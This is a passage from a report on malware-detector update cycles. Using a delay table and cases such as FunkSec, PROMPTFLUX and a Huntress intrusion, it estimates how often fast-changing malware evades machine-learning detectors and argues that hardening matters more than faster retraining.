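| Notice | 15 | 0.5 | Assumed: half the interval, and analysts select the new malware at once |
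| Label | 5 | 1 | 400 or 80 files (assumed), at the 2016 estimate of 80 a day |
| Retrain | 0.01 | 0.01 | Measured: about 15 minutes for one image-based Windows detector |
| Test | 2 | 2 | Assumed |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Total, D | 23 | 4.5 | |

Unit 42 found that FunkSec's developers compiled seven variants in six days, or roughly one a day. If we assume that each variant evaded the current detector, A would be 1. The malware would then get through 23/24 (96%) of the time with monthly updates and 4.5/5.5 (82%) of the time with daily updates, so updating thirty times as often would reduce its success rate by only 14 percentage points.

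If each successful variant instead took 30 days to produce, the shares would fall to 43% with monthly updates and 13% with daily ones. Against a fast attacker, a defender gains more from making each variant harder to produce than from shortening the update cycle. Hardening could do this, as could a detector based on behaviour that the malware cannot easily do without.

FunkSec itself gives a reason not to read the 96% as a forecast. Palo Alto Networks' products flagged all seven variants, so the speed at which the developers built variants does not show how fast they could evade detection. PROMPTFLUX is a more extreme case. This malware uses a language model to rewrite its code every hour, according to a Google report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). Each rewrite produces a different file, but that file may still be easy to detect.

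Other assumptions favour the defender. The example assumes analysts notice the new malware at the first opportunity, but in the AURORA tests, the 400 most uncertain apps contained less than a third of a month's errors. It also assumes an attacker waits for one variant to fail before starting the next. An attacker who works ahead, and needs less time than the defender, could evade detection continuously.

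Faster computers would barely change the totals, because most of the delay comes from waiting, labelling and testing. Even the slowest hardening method for the image-based detector took only about 18 hours. Defenders can block individual files sooner, after a sandbox run, as Palo Alto Networks did with the recipe app, without waiting for the model to be ready.

EMBER2024's challenge set cannot show how long antivirus companies took to detect its files, because Joyce and colleagues did not record the day each company first detected each file. Daily scans of the same files would provide that figure.

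Some attacks end before an update can arrive. In the intrusion Huntress investigated, the attacker ran the AI-written script within minutes of logging in and deployed a tool for copying data out about half an hour later. Even the daily schedule in the example would have delivered its update four days too late, so only defences already running could have stopped the theft.
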